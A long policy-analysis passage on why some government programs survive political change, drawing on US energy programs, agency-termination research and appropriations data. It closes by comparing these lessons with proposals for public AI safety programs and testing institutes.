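Obligating the money gave less protection than officials expected. They measured progress by the amount obligated, partly because they believed a later administration could not touch it. Fahs and colleagues report that at least $31 billion in unobligated money from the 2022 law was rescinded under Trump, and that the department also cancelled tens of billions of dollars in awards, many of them already obligated. Obligation does let recipients go to court, and some have won.

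Signing contracts faster would have protected more of the money but left less time to check the projects. That is risky because a loan guarantee can cost taxpayers a great deal, as the one for the Great Plains plant did. Fahs and colleagues suggest paying companies when they reach agreed milestones instead of reimbursing their costs. This protects taxpayers if a project fails, as the price guarantee for Union Oil's shale plant did. But the government also pays later, so more of the money is still unpaid when the next president takes office.

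## Does spreading money across districts protect a program?

Members of Congress tend to defend money that reaches their own voters, so program designers often try to spend some in as many districts as possible. Biden administration officials expected this to protect their energy programs through policy feedback, in which people and firms that come to depend on a program defend it. Policy feedback has kept some programs going for decades, but it did little to protect most of the clean energy tax credits that Congress passed in 2022.

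### What makes people defend a program

In 1935 the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "new policies create a new politics". *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) reviewed later research to explain how. In the simplest case, a program pays people, who then organize to keep the payments. After Congress made Civil War pensions more generous, veterans organized and demanded more.

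People also make plans around a program that are hard to undo. Since 1939 American workers' payroll taxes have paid current retirees' pensions. Switching to private accounts would force one generation to pay for its parents' pensions while saving for its own. Pierson thinks this helps explain why Ronald Reagan could not restructure Social Security. Britain's comparable scheme had not matured, and Margaret Thatcher's government shifted pensions toward private provision.

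Voters also have to notice a benefit and trace it to something the government did. A manufacturer knows that a tariff raises its profits, while shoppers who pay slightly more for a shirt rarely connect the price with trade policy. People are more likely to notice a large benefit that goes to one group at once than small payments scattered among strangers.

Spreading money across more districts gives more House members a stake in a program, but makes each stake smaller. Suppose Congress gives an imaginary Grid Storage Office $400 million. If the office spends $40 million in each of ten districts, it gains ten committed defenders in the House, but the other 425 members have no stake. If it spends $1 million in each of 400 districts, nearly every member has a stake, but hardly any voters notice the money.

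Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013) describes Model Cities, a 1960s antipoverty program that was supposed to concentrate on about a dozen distressed cities. By the time Congress passed it, 227 congressional districts were eligible, but total funding had not grown. No place received enough money to make the program worth defending, and a few years later the government merged it into another program.

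Benefits also need to arrive soon. Under the original Social Security law, taxes began in 1937 but pensions were not due to start until 1942. Congress moved the date up to 1940 and made the pensions more generous, partly because the program was losing popularity to a rival program that was already paying benefits. Congress passed Medicare in 1965, and it was running within a year.

Patashnik and Zelizer add that a law passed by one party on a close vote is at greater risk, because the losing party has a reason to keep fighting. They cite research finding that a federal spending program has about a 1% chance of ending in each of its first ten years, and a higher chance if the party makeup of Congress changes. A 1% yearly risk adds up to about 10% over a decade, so the Synthetic Fuels Corporation's quick end was unusual.

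Eric Patashnik's earlier book, *Reforms at Risk*, examines what happens to major reforms after they pass. Its main conclusion, according to Kelman's *How to sustain reforms* (2008), is that reforms last best when they change institutions. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, for example, it also set an end date for the board that had shielded them from competition. Once the board closed, airlines that disliked the new market had no agency to ask for the old rules.

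### Corn and the biofuel mandate

The Renewable Fuel Standard, the biofuel mandate that Congress enlarged in 2007, has survived despite missing one of its main goals. For 2022, the EPA required only about 630 million gallons of cellulosic fuel, 4% of the original target. But it left room for 15 billion gallons of ordinary biofuel, nearly all of it corn ethanol, which was the most the law allowed. The law's schedule of yearly amounts ended in 2022, and the EPA has set them since.

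Unlike cellulosic fuel, corn ethanol had an industry behind it. American ethanol production roughly doubled between 2007 and 2010, and about a third of the country's corn crop now goes to ethanol plants. Farmers know these plants raise demand for their corn, and many live in Midwestern states whose senators come from both parties. Cellulosic fuel had no such support, because almost nobody lost a job or a customer when the EPA cut the requirement for it.

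Corn growers were influential long before 2007, and Breetz found that corn and ethanol groups had concerns about such a large increase before they bargained for better terms. The mandate gave an already organized industry much more to defend.

The standard also needs no appropriation. Refiners that blend too little biofuel have to buy credits from companies that blended more than their share. Refiners and drivers bear the cost, so it never appears in the federal budget as spending. A president who dislikes the standard therefore has no budget line to cut, Congress has no money to take back, and repeal would not help pay for a tax cut. Opponents have to pass a law, which senators from corn states can usually block.

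Like shoppers who pay more because of a tariff, drivers who pay slightly more for fuel are unlikely to connect the price with the mandate. Refiners do, and they have fought the mandate for years, winning some exemptions but no repeal.

### A small program with centers in every state

The Manufacturing Extension Partnership depends on a yearly appropriation. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, and pays for centers that help small and medium-sized manufacturers improve their products and processes. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, shows that the White House requested no money for the program in fiscal 2027 while asking to more than double funding for CAISI, NIST's AI testing center. The House bill restored all $175 million for the program.

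The House was not generous to everyone, as a bill summary, House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*, makes clear:

| Program (millions of dollars) | 2026 | 2027 request | House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | 175 | 0 | 175 |
| NIST laboratories | 844 | 729 | 725 |
| Economic Development Administration | 467 | 20 | 323 |
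| Minority Business Development Agency | 50 | 4 | 14 |
| National Science Foundation | 8,800 | 4,000 | 7,000 |

NIST's laboratories, mainly in Maryland and Colorado, would get slightly less than the president requested, which fits the idea that a program with centers everywhere is safer than one with two main sites. But the House would cut the National Science Foundation, which funds research in every state, by a fifth. The Economic Development Administration, which helps struggling communities around the country, would lose almost a third.

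The partnership probably did better for other reasons too. Cutting it would save very little, both parties like to help the factory owners it serves, and it works through permanent local centers. If Congress divided $175 million evenly among House districts, each would get about $400,000, which few voters would notice. But a center's staff would notice a cut immediately, and they know the manufacturers they have helped. Patashnik and Zelizer note that a program with thinly spread benefits can still win support if the organizations providing the service have something to lose.

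The first Trump administration also proposed ending federal support for the partnership, but Congress kept funding it. In early December 2026 the government was still running on stopgap funding, and Congress had not settled the 2027 appropriation.

### The clean energy tax credits

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 created or expanded 20 tax credits for clean energy and energy efficiency. A tax credit reduces what a company or household owes, so it needs no yearly appropriation. But unlike the biofuel mandate, it costs the Treasury money, and Congress can use the savings from repealing it to pay for something else.

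The law's supporters also counted on geography to protect it. According to CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate*, 85% of the expected investment and 68% of the jobs were to go to Republican districts, by design. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked the Speaker to spare the credits, according to Brookings' *What will happen to the Inflation Reduction Act under a Republican trifecta*. *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) identified 32 House Republicans who might oppose a full repeal.

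In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a tax and spending bill that would end many of the credits early. A single Republican switching sides would have defeated it. But all 14 signers of the letter who were still in Congress voted for it, according to Breakthrough Journal's *After the Green Vortex*. The final version became law in July. The American Action Forum's *Evaluating the OBBBA's Energy Provisions* estimates that the law's changes to the credits will raise about $499 billion in net revenue over ten years.

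The cuts were very uneven. The dates and budget estimates below, which run through 2033 or 2034, come mostly from the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025):

| Credit | What the 2025 law did | Estimated effect on the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Ended it for vehicles acquired after September 2025 | Saves $190 billion |
| Home solar panels and efficiency improvements | Ended it after 2025 | Saves $99 billion |
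| Wind and solar power | Required projects to start construction by July 4, 2026, or produce power by the end of 2027 | Saves up to $152 billion, including limits on other clean power |
| Factories making clean energy parts | Ended it sooner for some products and added restrictions | Saves $49 billion |
| Hydrogen | Required construction to start by the end of 2027, five years earlier than before | Saves $6 billion |
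| Storage, geothermal, hydropower and new nuclear plants | Kept the full credit for projects started by the end of 2033, with limits on foreign ties | Included with wind and solar |
| Existing nuclear plants | Kept it, with limits on foreign ties | None |
| Carbon capture | Kept it and raised it for reused carbon | Costs $11 billion |
| Biofuels and other clean fuels | Extended it from 2027 to 2029 | Costs $26 billion, including a separate biodiesel credit |

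*Assessing the Energy Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, observed that the cuts fell on provisions meant mainly to address climate change, such as the wind and solar subsidies. The credits that did best went to industries Republicans already supported. Farmers gained from the biofuel credit, which Congress made more generous while cutting the others.

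### Why the new factories did not save the credits

One explanation is that voters did not know who was responsible for the projects. Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley surveyed more than 5,000 people in 2024 for *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns* (2026). People who lived near a new clean energy project were more likely to have noticed it, but no more likely to credit Joe Biden. DeSmith reports in *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* that 49% of respondents thought their governor was at least partly responsible and 41% gave Biden some credit.

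The researchers also collected public statements about more than 300 projects. Companies and governors talked about the projects most, and both mentioned state and local officials more often than they mentioned the Biden administration. Biden spoke about the projects often just after the law passed, then less and less. Wadley suggests a possible reason in *Voters credit governors, not Biden White House, for clean energy projects*. Attaching the president's name to a factory in a Republican area might have turned people there against it. If so, the administration could not easily win credit for a project without making it more partisan.

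In the Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up*, Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd found no sign that counties with new clean energy factories gave Kamala Harris more support in 2024 than similar counties without them. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) compared votes for president, Congress and governor and also found no consistent reward or punishment from voters.

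Bergquist and Shepherd then interviewed people near two Ford battery plants, one in Michigan and one in Kentucky. The Kentucky plant was expected to bring 5,000 jobs, one for every 22 residents of its county. Local leaders were enthusiastic, but most thought the plants would go ahead whatever happened to federal incentives. Building trades union leaders did connect the plants to federal policies, though one had trouble persuading his members that Donald Trump would end those policies. Most of the plants' future workers had not been hired yet and so could not organize, but neighbors who disliked the Michigan project did, and in August 2024 they helped replace three township board members who had supported it. In December 2025 Ford announced that it would shift both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the Kentucky workers.

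Some evidence suggests that investment did change opinions. *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (2026) studied places that qualified for larger tax credits because of their ties to the fossil fuel industry. These places attracted 33% more renewable investment than comparison counties, and support for renewable energy policies rose more where investment was greater, especially among Republicans. This is compatible with the election studies, because a voter can come to like wind farms and still vote for a party that ends the tax credits for them if other issues matter more to that voter.

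Three years may also have been too short for the credits, a possibility that Social Europe's *When Ideology Trumps Economic Interests* mentions. Companies had announced $843 billion of clean energy investment since 2022 but had spent only $321 billion when the House took up the bill, according to a New York Times report summarized in The Daily Climate's *Republicans push to repeal clean energy tax breaks, putting companies in limbo*. More finished factories would probably have helped. But Bergquist and Shepherd doubt that passing the law earlier would have changed much, because both of their plants had begun before it mattered. Wind and solar power also lost, despite having received federal tax credits for decades.

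The 2025 law weakened resistance by sparing people who already had their money. Wind and solar projects that began construction before 2025 kept their older credits, and developers had another year to start new ones. One local leader told Bergquist and Shepherd, "What we've got, the money we need, it's in place." Car buyers had even less reason to object. The Congressional Research Service reports that 487,990 people claimed the credit for new electric vehicles in 2023, worth $6,709 on average. Ending the credit cost those buyers nothing, and most people who would have claimed it in 2027 did not yet know they would.

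Finally, there was no separate vote on the credits, so a Republican who wanted to save them had to vote against the party's main tax bill. According to Breakthrough Journal, members were more concerned about party loyalty, Medicaid and the deduction for state and local taxes than about the credits. The American Clean Power Association, the main lobby for renewable power, spent a record $3.8 million in the second quarter of 2025 (E&E News, *Lobbyists spent millions to save green energy. Wins were few*). Renewable energy companies got more time to start projects, which was worth a lot to those with projects ready to build, but they did not save the credits.

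### When the theory holds

Spreading money across districts is weak protection by itself. It works much better when the recipients depend on the program year after year, know that they do, and already have allies in the party that wants to cut it. Corn growers and the manufacturing centers meet all three conditions, while most buyers of electric cars meet none. Wind and solar developers knew what they stood to lose, but too few Republicans would break with their party over it.

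How Congress votes on a program also affects whether it survives. Appropriators could restore $175 million for the manufacturing centers without defying their party on anything larger. The biofuel mandate is safer still, since repealing it would raise no money. Three programs are too few to show how much each of these conditions contributes to a program's survival, and the two that survived benefited from several at once.

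### Protection for programs that do not work

People and firms that benefit from a program will defend it whether or not it works. Linda Cohen and Roger Noll found that Clinch River's contractors kept that project alive for years after its purpose had gone. Pierson made a related point about lock-in, that people can act sensibly on their own and still get stuck with an arrangement that is worse for everyone. On this view, the end of the clean energy credits was good news, and a Daily Herald columnist, in *A rare and encouraging rollback of government handouts*, welcomed it as an unusual defeat for special interests.

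The critics have some evidence. *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* found that the response to the credits looks much smaller after accounting for projects that companies would have built anyway. The government got nothing extra for the money it spent on those projects. That does not show that the credits as a whole were a waste, but Congress would have found it harder to fix the problem if the credits had had a full set of loyal beneficiaries.

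Leaving programs unprotected does not solve this either, because a program without defenders can be cancelled for reasons unrelated to its results. Opponents ended federal support for solar cells early even though the technology was succeeding. It would be better to have defenders who lose their own money if the program fails, as Union Oil did under its price guarantee.

An expiration date is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because beneficiaries can lobby to remove it. The 1988 law that created the manufacturing centers limited each one to six years of federal money, but Congress dropped that limit in 1998. Beneficiaries may also gain when Congress changes how it measures success. The clean fuel credit pays more for fuel with lower emissions. When farmers grow corn for fuel, other farmers may clear land elsewhere to replace the lost food crops, which releases carbon dioxide. In 2025 Congress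 extended the credit and barred officials from counting those emissions.

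## What do the programs that lasted have in common?

The corn ethanol mandate and the manufacturing centers have lasted for years, but copying what they share may not help other programs last, because programs that ended may have shared it too. Someone who studies only the survivors cannot tell, a problem known as survivor bias. Several political scientists have therefore counted the agencies and programs that ended as well as those that remain.

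### How often agencies end

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Agencies Immortal?* (1976) has survivor bias. Of the 421 agencies that existed in 1923, 1973 or both, Kaufman found that only 27 had ended. But he left out every agency that began after 1923 and closed before 1973, which made agencies look much less likely to close than they were.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) tracks 426 agencies that began between 1946 and 1997, using a government manual that lists closed agencies as well as current ones. By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 had ended (59%, which the article misprints as 62%). The data cover 6,550 years of agency life, so about 3.8% of agencies ended in an average year.

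Lewis then estimated how different conditions change an agency's yearly risk of ending. He used a Cox model, which compares each agency that ended with those that had reached the same age without ending. With this model, he did not have to assume that the risk rises or falls as agencies get older.

| Condition | Effect on the yearly risk of ending |
|---|---|
| The president's party differs from the one in office when the agency began | Up about 67% |
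| One party holds the White House and Congress | About doubled |
| The country is at war | More than doubled |
| Congress created the agency by law | About halved |
| The agency has its own line in the budget | No clear effect |

If the usual risk is 3% a year, an unfriendly president raises it to 5%. A new majority in the House had no clear effect by itself. The risk was highest when one party had controlled the White House and Congress at the agency's creation and the other party later controlled both. Lewis estimates that this raised the risk by 236%, to more than three times the normal level. But he seems to have added the separate effects, and this kind of model requires multiplying them, which gives nearly five times the normal level.

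Party control also affects how politicians respond to failure. In 1950 and 1951, congressional investigators found that outsiders had influenced loans by the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender. Both parties agreed that the agency had a problem, but Democrats wanted to reorganize it and Republicans wanted to abolish it. Congress voted to close it in 1953, when Republicans held both Congress and the White House.

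Lewis counted an agency as ended if it got a new name, a new location and new functions, but not if it only changed its name or moved whole into another department. In many of the cases he counted, the work continued. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining duties to a new board in the Transportation Department. So the 59% overstates how much government work stopped.

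### The dangerous middle years

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, used nearly the same data to study whether agencies become less likely to be ended as they age. They excluded temporary agencies, leaving 398, and 227 of those had ended. The economist Anthony Downs had argued that an agency is weakest at birth and grows safer as it gains allies.

Carpenter and Lewis expected politicians to wait before closing an agency, because closing one is expensive and hard to reverse, and because politicians rarely get clear evidence about how well it works. The clear evidence they do get is usually a scandal or a failure. Politicians therefore give a new agency some time and close it only if enough bad news accumulates. On this theory, an agency's risk of being closed starts low, rises to a peak and then falls.

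The data fit this theory better than Downs's, but the timing of the peak is uncertain. The article's abstract gives the simplest estimate, about five years, while its conclusion gives twelve. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation closed in its sixth year, within that range.

Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to end when the federal deficit was large, although politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money. Closing an agency costs money at first, because the government has to pay departing staff, move the remaining work and often win over the agency's defenders with other spending. In 1996 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary told Congress that abolishing her department would save little, because most of its duties would continue.

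The deficit finding is weaker than the one about party control. It shrinks when the analysis accounts for how many new agencies the government was creating, and in one of the three models it is no longer statistically significant. The study also counts only formal closures, so an office that has lost most of its staff and money still counts as open. Nor does the study count cancellations of unspent money, which Congress imposed on the Synthetic Fuels Corporation when deficits were high.

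### Programs end less often than they change

Congress can end one of an agency's programs without touching the others. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) tracked programs instead of agencies. Their data cover all 2,059 federal programs established between 1971 and 2003, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. They compared the Congress that created each program with later ones and found that programs changed or ended more often when control of Congress switched parties. Program terminations rose sharply in Ronald Reagan's first year as president, when Republicans also took over the Senate.

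In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Eric Patashnik cited this study's estimate that a program has a 4% to 5% chance of ending or changing into something else in each year of its first decade. At 4.5% a year, about 37% of programs would end or change within ten years. The 1% yearly risk that Patashnik and Zelizer gave covers only outright endings, so most of that 37% would still exist in some form, though their supporters might not recognize them.

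### How the risks add up

Small yearly risks compound over time. Suppose a program has a 3% chance of ending in an ordinary year and a 20% chance in a year when the other party takes control. If control changes three times in twelve years, the program has to get through nine ordinary years and three dangerous ones:

0.97⁹ × 0.80³ = 0.76 × 0.51 = 0.39

So it has about a 39% chance of lasting twelve years. The table shows how the odds change with different assumptions:

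| Assumption | Chance of lasting twelve years |
|---|---|
| 3% in ordinary years, 20% in years of changed control | 39% |
| Ordinary risk halved to 1.5% | 45% |
| Risk in years of changed control halved to 10% | 55% |
| No changes of control | 69% |

Halving the risk of cancellation in the three dangerous years helps a program more than halving it in the other nine. Managers can therefore run a program well in every ordinary year and still leave it exposed to most of that risk.

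The 20% is an assumption, and it is high for an average agency. Lewis's estimates imply that a complete change of party control raises a 3% risk to between 10% and 15%. But 20% may be reasonable for a program that one party created over the other's objections. The sum also counts only the first year after each change, but in Lewis's data the risk stays high as long as the unfriendly party is in power.

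### Small projects and large plants

These studies measure survival, not whether a program deserved to survive. The most thorough attempt to find out whether federal energy research was worth its cost is the National Research Council's *Energy Research at DOE* (2001), which a House subcommittee requested. The Council's committee examined 17 projects on energy efficiency and 22 fossil fuel programs, including the crisis-era work on synthetic fuel. It estimated these costs and economic benefits, in 1999 dollars:

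| Research | Cost to the department | Economic benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency, 1978–2000 | about $7 billion | about $30 billion |
| Fossil energy, 1978–1986 | $6.0 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Fossil energy, 1986–2000 | $4.5 billion | $7.4 billion |

Three small projects on buildings produced most of the efficiency benefit. They cost the department $11.6 million in total:

- better refrigerator compressors ($1.6 million)
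- electronic ballasts, which control the current in fluorescent lamps ($6 million)
- window glass with a coating that reduces heat loss ($4 million)

Oak Ridge National Laboratory started the compressor project and hired a manufacturer to improve the machines. Between 1980 and 1989, their cooling per unit of electricity rose by half. The laboratory estimated that the improvements cost the manufacturer $3 to $8 per compressor, according to the National Academies. Federal efficiency standards helped bring the new technology into kitchens, and the Academies' committee thought such standards were extremely important. The better refrigerators also saved their buyers money, unlike synthetic fuel.

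A fossil fuel program also produced one of the largest benefits in the whole review. It worked on cutting nitrogen oxides, a pollutant from power plants, and cost the department $67 million. By contrast, much of the $2.3 billion for turning coal directly into liquid fuel went to large plants that the department started before testing the technology at an intermediate size. The committee judged that forcing technologies into use before they were economic had not worked.

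Small projects fail too. The department spent $30 million on a heat pump with an unusual engine, and it never succeeded. But nobody can know in advance which few projects will succeed, so it helps to try many, and $2.3 billion would have paid for about 230 projects of $10 million each.

The figures have limits. The committee declined to compare the returns on the two research programs in detail because they served such different industries. It chose the 17 efficiency projects by judgment, not at random, and they covered only about a fifth of efficiency spending. It also could not always separate the department's contribution from that of companies. But the three building projects cost so little that they would have been worth the money even if the department was responsible for only a tiny part of their benefit.

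### Good results did not protect the budget

Congress cut the efficiency program anyway. Its research budget fell from $484 million in 1980 to $146 million in 1989, in 1999 dollars, before rising to $547 million in 2000. Funding for buildings research, which produced the three big successes, fell from $179 million in 1980 to $39 million in 1987 and was still well below its 1980 level in 2000. Much of the benefit came later, as households replaced old refrigerators and builders installed new windows, so the program could show Congress little of it in 1981.

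Congress also protected research that produced little. Magnetohydrodynamics generates electricity by passing very hot, electrically charged gas through a magnetic field. The Energy Department requested money for this research only once between 1982 and 1993, but Congress appropriated about $450 million in those years. The committee found no direct benefits and only limited additions to knowledge. It recommended that the department set technical milestones for each project and invite outside experts to review them, which would make it politically harder for Congress to keep funding a failing project.

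A long history and loyal supporters do not always save a weak program. Since the 1960s, the federal government had put $1 billion into a gas-cooled reactor program at General Atomics, a San Diego company. In 1995 the Energy Department's director of nuclear energy told Congress that 30 years of funding had been "without tangible benefit", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Falling Federal Support Dims Nuclear Industry's Future*. Congress cancelled the program that year, soon after Republicans won both chambers. Environmentalists and fiscal conservatives had joined forces against it, as they had at Clinch River. Results can influence individual politicians, though. For example, Rep. Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican who supported the cuts, praised progress in solar research and promised to keep funding it.

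### ARPA-E

Congress created the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) in 2007, modeled on the military's research agency, to fund energy ideas that companies consider too risky. It deliberately makes many fairly small, short awards to universities and companies, usually of a few million dollars each, and expects many of them to fail. The first Trump administration repeatedly asked Congress to close it, but Congress kept funding it.

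ARPA-E's design probably helped it last. It has no single plant whose rising cost opponents can attack, so a failed project does not threaten the agency. It can also point to early signs of success, such as private investment in companies it has funded, long before their technologies reach the market. Both explanations are plausible, but we cannot tell from one agency which of them mattered.

ARPA-E's protection has weakened in Trump's second term. Its budget was $460 million in 2025. The House proposed $350 million for 2026, according to Hill Heat's *Markup of FY26 Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Bill* (2025), and the final amount was about the same. The House's proposed cut to ARPA-E was much larger than the bill's overall cut of less than 1% (Congressional Research Service, 2025), but smaller than its cut to the Energy Department's renewable energy and efficiency office,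 which was almost half.

For 2027 the administration asked to cut ARPA-E's budget by another $150 million, to about $200 million. A House committee chose $300 million, according to *Appropriations Update*. The request would also shift the agency's priorities from reducing emissions and electrification to artificial intelligence, fusion fuels and critical minerals, as ASME's *President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of Energy* explains. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* describes ARPA-E's research as support for the goal of "restoring U.S. energy dominance."

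Whether ARPA-E has survived depends on what its supporters wanted from it. The staff, legal powers and method of choosing projects may remain, and a later administration could use them for clean energy again. But researchers whose awards end in 2027 may have left the field by then.

### The national laboratories

Some of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories began with the Manhattan Project. Los Alamos designed the bomb. Oak Ridge tested ways to make the bomb's fuel, and by 1980 it was also working on refrigerators.

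A laboratory can change its work more easily than a power plant can. Its chemists, engineers and computers can move to a new problem, and because it runs many projects for different parts of government, cancelling one does not close it. Congress cancelled the Clinch River reactor, which was planned for a site near Oak Ridge, but Oak Ridge's laboratory carried on. The solar laboratory in Colorado also survived Reagan's cuts. Both laboratories have fixed sites, so a fixed site is not always the weakness it was for the reactor.

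Adaptability is only part of the explanation. The government still needs Los Alamos to maintain nuclear weapons, so the laboratory never fully lost its original mission. Laboratories also employ thousands of people in one place, which gives local members of Congress a strong reason to defend them. Even after closing an old nuclear site, the government has to keep paying for it. The Department of Energy's 2027 budget request includes about $8.2 billion to clean up contaminated sites.

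An institution that can always find a new mission may choose a bad one, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with the breeder reactor.

### Which features have evidence behind them?

Five features often come up as reasons for a program's survival:

| Feature | Evidence about survival | What the evidence rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A law that creates the agency | About half the yearly risk of ending | Data on about 400 agencies |
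| A modest, steady budget | Size made no clear difference | Data on size; a few cases on steadiness |
| Many small projects | ARPA-E and the laboratories lasted | A few cases |
| Early, measurable results | Efficiency research lost most of its budget before its benefits were clear, while magnetohydrodynamics kept its money without results | A few cases |
| A mission that can change | The laboratories and ARPA-E lasted | A few cases |

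A founding law is the best-supported explanation for why some programs lasted, since a president usually needs Congress to abolish an agency that Congress created. The law may not be the only reason, though, because Congress tends to write laws for agencies that many members already favor, and their backing would protect those agencies anyway. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation was created by law and still closed within six years.

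Lewis also tested whether a small budget helps an agency survive, and found no clear link between starting budget and survival among 247 agencies. He did not measure how much each budget rose and fell, so his result does not show whether a steady budget helps. The energy programs suggest that steadiness matters, since the ones that grew fastest in the late 1970s also shrank fastest in the early 1980s.

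The evidence for the other three features comes from programs that people remember because they lasted. This survivor bias is a particular problem when judging whether an adaptable mission helps. Researchers count an agency that changes its work as a survivor if it keeps its name, but as terminated if it gets a new name and location. Lewis's data exclude research institutions, including the national laboratories, so there is no matching list of closed laboratories to compare them with.

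The Office of Technology Assessment shows why such a list would be useful. Congress created the office by law in 1972 to study the effects of new technology. It had a modest budget, produced many separate reports, and had a mission flexible enough to expand into subjects such as health care, but Congress closed it in 1995. Republican leaders said they wanted to trim Congress's own spending, but many Republicans thought the office had moved beyond its original purpose. The Democratic majority had let it expand, but it had too few supporters in the party that took over.

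## How far does public AI safety work resemble the energy programs?

People who want the government to do much more about AI often take the Manhattan Project and Apollo as their models, as energy planners did in the 1970s. These AI proposals are far larger than the testing institutes and computing programs that governments fund now, and the energy record applies differently to each.

### Two models for a crash program

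The most detailed plan is *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), written by the economist Samuel Hammond for the Foundation for American Innovation. Hammond wanted the government to compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a venture under the Energy Department or another civilian agency. The companies would disclose their plans in confidence and write shared safety rules. The government would build its own data centers, some of them "air-gapped", or cut off from outside networks, so that a dangerous model could not escape onto the internet. Outside scientists would get large models to study, and federal agencies would get a place to train models on sensitive data.

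The rules would depend on risk. Companies could freely build products on existing models. Before training somewhat stronger ones, they would have to disclose their plans and accept outside audits. They could do the riskiest training only inside the government's secure data centers.

Hammond also wanted the government to train models more powerful than any company could profitably build, including dangerous ones, so that it could learn what they do years before such models reached the market. The plan would cost several billion dollars, compared with $24 billion in today's money for the original Manhattan Project. But the cost of staying ahead of companies rises quickly. Hammond estimated that GPT-4, then the leading model, cost no more than $200 million to train. Two years later, Chessen and Martell (2025) wrote in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that training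 costs could reach $100 billion by 2027.

Other people have used the Manhattan Project's name for a nearly opposite purpose. In November 2024, a congressional commission on China proposed a program to develop AI at least as capable as humans but gave no specific investment strategies, according to Tong's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, called the proposed program a "suicide race".

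Chessen and Martell opposed the Manhattan Project model because they thought secret, military development would make the public suspicious of AI. They pointed to nuclear power, which lost public trust despite causing only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years. They preferred an open, civilian program like Apollo that would spread AI through the economy, fund neglected research and uses such as health care, study safety and security, collect data, expand energy production and conduct diplomacy with China.

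Safety is only one of those seven aims. As with energy research, nobody could say when such a program had finished. Chessen and Martell say Apollo cost the equivalent of $100 billion a year today, but it took that large a share of the economy only at its peak.

### Selling fuel and testing models

Synthetic fuel failed mainly because it cost more than ordinary fuel. A testing institute does not have this problem, because nobody has to buy its results. If its staff find that a model helps amateurs make a pathogen, the developer can fix the model, officials can act on the warning, and rival companies can check their own models for the same flaw. The government pays for the work and uses it, as it did with the atomic bomb.

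Private companies could do some of this work. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), reports that twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they would manage the risks of more capable models. But most such efforts are voluntary. A company has little reason to publicize its own model's faults and usually has no right to inspect a rival's unreleased model. Hammond argued that companies also underinvest in understanding how models work, because they will not spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a less capable model just because it is easier to study.

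Security against foreign governments is another gap. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by RAND, a research organization, that without government help, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing their models. So the case for public money is stronger here than it was for fuel plants, which companies would have built if the fuel had been profitable. But companies know their own models best, and outside testers depend on them for access.

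Testing is also cheap compared with energy programs. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of AI safety and security research from 1 to 5 on how much solving the area's problems would reduce severe harm, and on whether $10 million over two years would produce significant progress. Tests for dangerous capabilities rated very highly. For example, tests of whether models can help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons scored 4.67 for reducing harm and 4.33 for progress.

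Only 53 of the 515 researchers invited took part, and each of those two scores came from three people. Respondents also rated fields they had chosen as their own, which probably raised the scores. Still, the survey gives a rough idea of which work needs a large program. Respondents rated eight areas as important but unlikely to advance much for $10 million, including protecting models from theft and understanding their internal reasoning.

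The government spends heavily on AI for other purposes. In July 2026, federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Energy Department to speed up research with AI across 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The two testing institutes' budgets are a small fraction of that. Federal research funding as a whole was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

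The AI industry is more divided than the oil companies were in 1979. OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules in June 2026, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision. Yet Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. By October the group had reported no new donations for a quarter, while groups favoring safety rules had become major spenders (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Companies can support rules in general while resisting strict ones, much as energy lobbyists accepted large targets in exchange for better terms.

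### What plays the part of the oil price?

Voters judged the urgency of the energy problem by the oil price, which also determined what synthetic fuel was worth. When the price stopped rising, the program lost both its public support and its economic purpose.

AI risk has no equivalent of the oil price. The closest is official concern, which determines how much money safety work gets and depends on incidents and on fear of falling behind China. Cheap oil made synthetic fuel less useful, but official concern about AI can fall while the danger stays the same or grows, because a year without an accident does not make the models any less capable.

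Testing also produces some of the evidence that testing is needed, so a government that closes its testing institute loses reports that might have persuaded it to reopen one. By contrast, the oil price that made the case for synthetic fuels would have been the same if Congress had never created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation.

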